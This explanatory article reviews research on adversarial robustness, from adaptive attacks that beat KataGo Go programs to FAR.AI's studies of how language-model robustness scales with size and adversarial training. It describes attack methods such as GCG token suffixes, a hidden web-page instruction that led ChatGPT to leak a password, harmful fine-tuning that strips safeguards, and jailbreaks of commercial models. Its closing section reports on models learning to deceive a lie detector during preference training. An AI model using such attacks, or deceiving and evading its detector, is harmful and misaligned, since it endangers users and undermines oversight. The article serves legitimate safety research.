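All three defended programs lost to adaptive attacks, which are developed against the defended program itself. None was human-robust, because each lost to attacks that an amateur can counter. An amateur facing a cyclic attack can capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured, and one facing the gift attack can decline to give up the stones. More search helped, but the programs needed more of it to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat fixed copies of themselves.

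Still, the defenses made attacks harder. The original adversary quickly progressed from beating the undefended 2022 KataGo network when it used little search to winning 97% of games when it used 4,096 visits. The separately trained adversary could not make the same progress against the final victim of the nine rounds, and an attacker who knew only the finished program might well have given up there. But the last adversary in the series won 59% of games against that victim at 4,096 visits, so the weakness was still present, though harder to find.

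Stopping known attacks also took relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. A rough calculation for KataGo gives a similar result. Its training used about 8,000 GPU-days between the December 2023 and May 2024 networks. If about 0.3% of that went on games from special positions, the patches took around 24 GPU-days, while the researchers used 293 to get past them. The attack still succeeded because the patches didn't cover the next kind of ring.

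The researchers thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. That depends on how well training on some rings carries over to others, and both Wu's account and the nine rounds suggest that it carries over poorly.

Finding attacks took the most compute, so the researchers proposed ways to find them with less. One is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the victim's internal calculations instead of searching for real sequences of moves that cause the same error. They also suggested replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of strategies, or that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. DeepNash used the second of these methods to learn Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. A third proposal was to let the victim keep learning while an attacker probes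 it. In all of these experiments, the victim stayed frozen while the adversary trained, often for hundreds of GPU-days, an advantage that a real attacker might not have.

### Reception and current KataGo networks

Nature covered the study in a July 2024 news article, which Scientific American reprinted as *Can AI Be Superhuman?* Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the study "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably. Gleave told the reporter that his team had started describing such programs as "typically superhuman". Wu similarly described them as superhuman on average, but not in the worst cases.

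The article gave the adversaries' win rates as 91%, 81% and 78% but left out how many positions the victims searched, so readers couldn't tell that the 81% fell to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many. Gleave also argued that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, there is little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks in ChatGPT. The experiments make that plausible but don't test it, and a chatbot's developers can use defenses that have no equivalent in Go, such as blocking a user who keeps trying to break the rules.

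KataGo has changed considerably since then. A larger and stronger series of networks came out in May 2024, but the researchers didn't attack it because they would have had to change their software substantially. KataGo's training website lists more strong networks from March and April 2026. KataGo's May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026), and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, later announced that KataGo had released transformer networks (*Transformers are here*). These networks play better, but the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect the change of design alone to remove the cyclic flaw.

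Training to fix KataGo's blind spots continued through 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page, which also notes that Go networks remain relatively weak with very large groups and races to capture. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in a 2026 interview in *Go Lives* that KataGo's community still collects positions the program misreads so that it can be trained on them. But KataGo's update log and release notes through May 2026 report no tests against newly trained adversaries, so the measured win rates describe KataGo as it was in mid-2024.

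The best-known recent human win over KataGo doesn't fill that gap. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. By Morse's account, Shin won with careful conventional play, helped in one game by a long opening sequence he had memorized.

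## Whether larger language models are more robust

Great skill did not make Go programs robust, but robustness might still improve as AI systems grow, and growth has driven much of the progress in language models. In its 2023 essay, FAR.AI asked how quickly robustness improves with scale compared with capability. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between what systems can do and what they can do reliably under attack will widen. If both improve at the same rate, the gap and the balance between attackers and defenders will stay about the same. If robustness improves faster, the gap should close as developers build larger models, and researchers could work on other problems.

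*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) was the first large public study of how robustness changes with the size of language models. Gleave was a co-author, and most of the team worked at FAR.AI.

### Models, tasks and attacks

The researchers used two families of models. Pythia has ten models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained all ten on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the main difference between them is size. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, performs much better but comes in fewer sizes. The researchers used versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

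Most of the tests were classification tasks with two possible labels. The models classified emails as spam or not (Spam) and film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB). In two harder tasks, Helpful and Harmless, they had to pick the more helpful or the less harmful of two chatbot conversations. Two artificial tasks involved checking a password and comparing the lengths of two words. The researchers trained each model on up to 20,000 examples of a task before attacking it. They also tested whether attacks could get Qwen2.5 chat models to answer harmful questions that they had refused, with GPT-4o as the judge.

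The attacker could add a few tokens to the input but change nothing else, so a spam email was still spam after the attack. The simplest attack, RandomToken, tries random strings of ten tokens until one works or it reaches a set limit. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), one of the strongest attacks at the time, also adds ten tokens. It uses the model's weights to calculate which replacements are most likely to cause a mistake, tests the best candidates, keeps one and repeats. A third attack, BEAST, builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time without using the weights.

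Howe and colleagues defined attack success as the share of a model's initially correct classifications that become wrong after the attack. They left out inputs that the model already got wrong so that its ordinary errors would not count as poor robustness.

They also measured how much computation each side used, as a fraction of the computation for pretraining, the model's initial training on general text. They estimated the number of operations in pretraining as

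C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For a Pythia model with 2.6 billion parameters, this gives about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations, so an attack that costs a millionth of pretraining takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Each step of an attack costs more on a larger model, but pretraining costs more in the same proportion. A given number of steps is therefore the same fraction of pretraining for every Pythia model.

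### The effect of size alone

Without adversarial training, larger models were often, but not always, harder to attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on Harmless but not on Spam, perhaps because larger models had written much of the family's training text and passed on some of their robustness to the smaller ones.

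Chance also had a large effect. For *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a post on early results, FAR.AI took copies of Pythia models saved during the last 3% of pretraining and trained each copy on the same tasks. Copies of the same model differed widely in robustness. These differences could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. FAR.AI's explanation was that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on normal inputs, only some of which also resist attacks.

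The researchers' description of this result changed as they ran more experiments. The workshop version, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), reported that, without defenses, size brought "little to no benefit". They later described a modest but unreliable benefit on most tasks. Earlier research by others was also mixed. As Howe and colleagues note, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were somewhat harder to break, but tested only three sizes. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that one attack, which fills a long prompt with examples of bad behavior, worked better on larger models.

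The attacker's computation was a much better predictor of success than the model's size. If p is the attack success rate and k is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(k) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore grow in proportion to kᵃ. To illustrate, if a is 1 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. Doubling the computation makes them 2 to 9, a success rate of about 18%. In most of the tests, a was smaller for larger models, so attackers gained less from extra computation. But success still rose steadily, which means that a model that withstands an attack at one budget may fail at a larger one.

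### The effect of adversarial training

The researchers then trained each model on attacks in rounds. In each round, they attacked some of the training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and normal examples. They strengthened the attack over the rounds, from 8 steps of GCG to 64.

Adversarial training improved robustness using much less computation than increasing model size. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), the best result from size alone was on IMDB, where attack success fell from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training cut attack success from 95% to 2% using less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. The models usually stayed as accurate on normal inputs, whereas the KataGo network that went through nine rounds of adversarial training became weaker at ordinary Go.

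Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. After five rounds on Spam, a short GCG attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model in the earlier version, and 1% of the time or less against the three largest. But each round takes more computation for a larger model, and smaller models reached the same level of robustness with less computation overall. Larger models have a big advantage when people have to write the attacks by hand, because examples are then scarce, but computation matters more when software generates them.

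### Attacks not seen in training

A defender rarely knows in advance which attacks a model will face, so the researchers also tested the trained models on different ones.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | All sizes became more robust, at similar rates |
| GCG | BEAST | All sizes became more robust |
| RandomToken | GCG | Attack success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models; larger models gained less |
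| GCG at the end of the input | GCG placed 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; some small ones stopped improving |
| GCG at the end of the input | GCG at the start | No size became reliably robust |

Large models did better when the attack came slightly before the end of the text, so they had learned to do more than ignore the last ten tokens. But moving the same kind of attack to the start defeated the training at every model size. The models were protected only against attacks fairly similar to those they had trained on, much as the Go programs learned to handle some rings but lost to others.

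The RandomToken result is a reason for caution about early findings. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reported that training on RandomToken helped only the larger models resist GCG. When the researchers later tested a much longer GCG attack, small models benefited more from the training. They suspected that small models could use simple tricks to lower attack success from nearly 100%, while larger models, which start out more robust, need to learn something more sophisticated.

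### The offense-defense balance

If attackers and defenders both get more computation, who benefits? To find out, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. The relationship can be approximated as

A = c · Dˢ

where D is the defender's computation for adversarial training, A is the computation the attacker needs for one input, and c is a constant for each model. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope s. At a slope of 1, attack success stays the same when both sides double their computation. Below 1, the attacker can keep up with a doubling by the defender while spending less than twice as much, so the attacker has the advantage.

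With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 10 times as much compute forces the attacker to use only about 3.2 times as much (10^0.5). To force the attacker to use 10 times as much, the defender would have to use 100 times as much.

The researchers gave no numerical values for the slopes they measured, but reported that all were below 1, whatever the model size. The slope was even less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from those used in training. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* had reported better results for defense, with the two sides roughly even for smaller models on Spam, though the attacker had the advantage on IMDB. That version used a 5% success rate as its target.

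The slope also doesn't measure how much computation each side needs in absolute terms. On Spam, adversarial training took roughly 0.01% to 1% of pretraining computation, while attacking one input took about a hundred-millionth to a millionth. The defender therefore used around 10,000 times as much computation as the attacker. This ratio somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because a developer does the training once, whereas an attacker needs more computation for each input. But an attacker who needs only one success can stop after a few tries. In an October talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) called the balance "very offense dominated" and said that adversarial training had to become orders of magnitude more efficient to be a viable defense. He still recommended that leading developers use it, since they have access to far more computation than FAR.AI.

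Howe and colleagues nevertheless wrote, in the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, that larger models "might give defense the advantage in the long run". When adversarial training used the same amount of computation relative to pretraining, larger models took more computation to attack, also relative to pretraining, so c in the formula rises with model size. If c keeps rising, a large enough model could take more computation to attack than to defend, even with a slope below 1.

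That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the main Spam comparison had 6.7 billion parameters and the trend would have to close a roughly 10,000-fold gap. The researchers also found that larger models kept their initial advantage during adversarial training but didn't add to it, so it is less clear that the training itself favors larger models. Gleave had been more pessimistic in his talk, arguing that the balance doesn't change much with size because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit.

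### From small classifiers to today's models

Gleave acknowledged in the talk that the Pythia models were small and not very good. They were particularly weak on Helpful and Harmless, where no model reached 75% accuracy even before an attack. Those two tasks are closest to what a reward model does, so the study provides less evidence about helper systems than its results on spam might suggest.

In the chat-model test, which was closer to how people use AI, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. But Alibaba had already given them safety training, so size was probably not the only cause. The attacks were still short strings of mostly meaningless tokens, and real attacks can be much more elaborate. Gleave described one in which a web page contained hidden instructions that led ChatGPT to send a password from the user's earlier chats to an attacker. He expected that enough adversarial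 training would protect models against attacks that use meaningless strings. But he thought that attacks resembling social engineering, such as getting a model to adopt a persona, might work better as models become more capable.

Tampering with a model's training may also work better on larger models. FAR.AI reported in October 2024 that small amounts of harmful data could remove safeguards, and that larger models were more vulnerable in tests of 23 models from eight families. These attacks change the model itself, so adversarial training on inputs might not help.

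In 2025, FAR.AI found that safeguards with several layers could still have exploitable weaknesses. By 2026, it was testing the safeguards of leading commercial models directly. In May 2026, it reported that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in 98% to 100% of attempts. In September, an attack adapted to the coding tool Qoder CLI succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious hacking requests.

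In July 2026, FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which compared four leading models under the same conditions. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. All four models were highly capable, so capability alone can't explain the difference. The developers' choice of safeguards is a more likely explanation, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of size. The models that held might also fail against a better-funded attacker. The introduction to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard from The Cognitive Revolution, described Gleave as having been "until recently fairly bearish" about defenses against misuse.

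None of these tests shows whether a model in training learns to exploit the system that checks it, which was the concern behind FAR.AI's argument for robustness. A FAR.AI study from June 2026 comes closer, examining preference learning (methods that include RLHF) with a lie detector added to catch deceptive answers. The detector is a helper system, and a model could in principle learn to deceive without setting it off. Across Llama and Qwen models, undetected deception was less common in larger models, and the method could work without the trusted labelers it had previously used. This held only if the detector's training data covered the kinds of material the model was being trained on.

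This result is more encouraging than the 2023 essay might have led readers to expect, since the larger models didn't get better at evading the detector. But the condition is demanding, because developers would most want to rely on such a detector when a model is learning to do something new, which is also when the detector's training data is least likely to cover the model's behavior.
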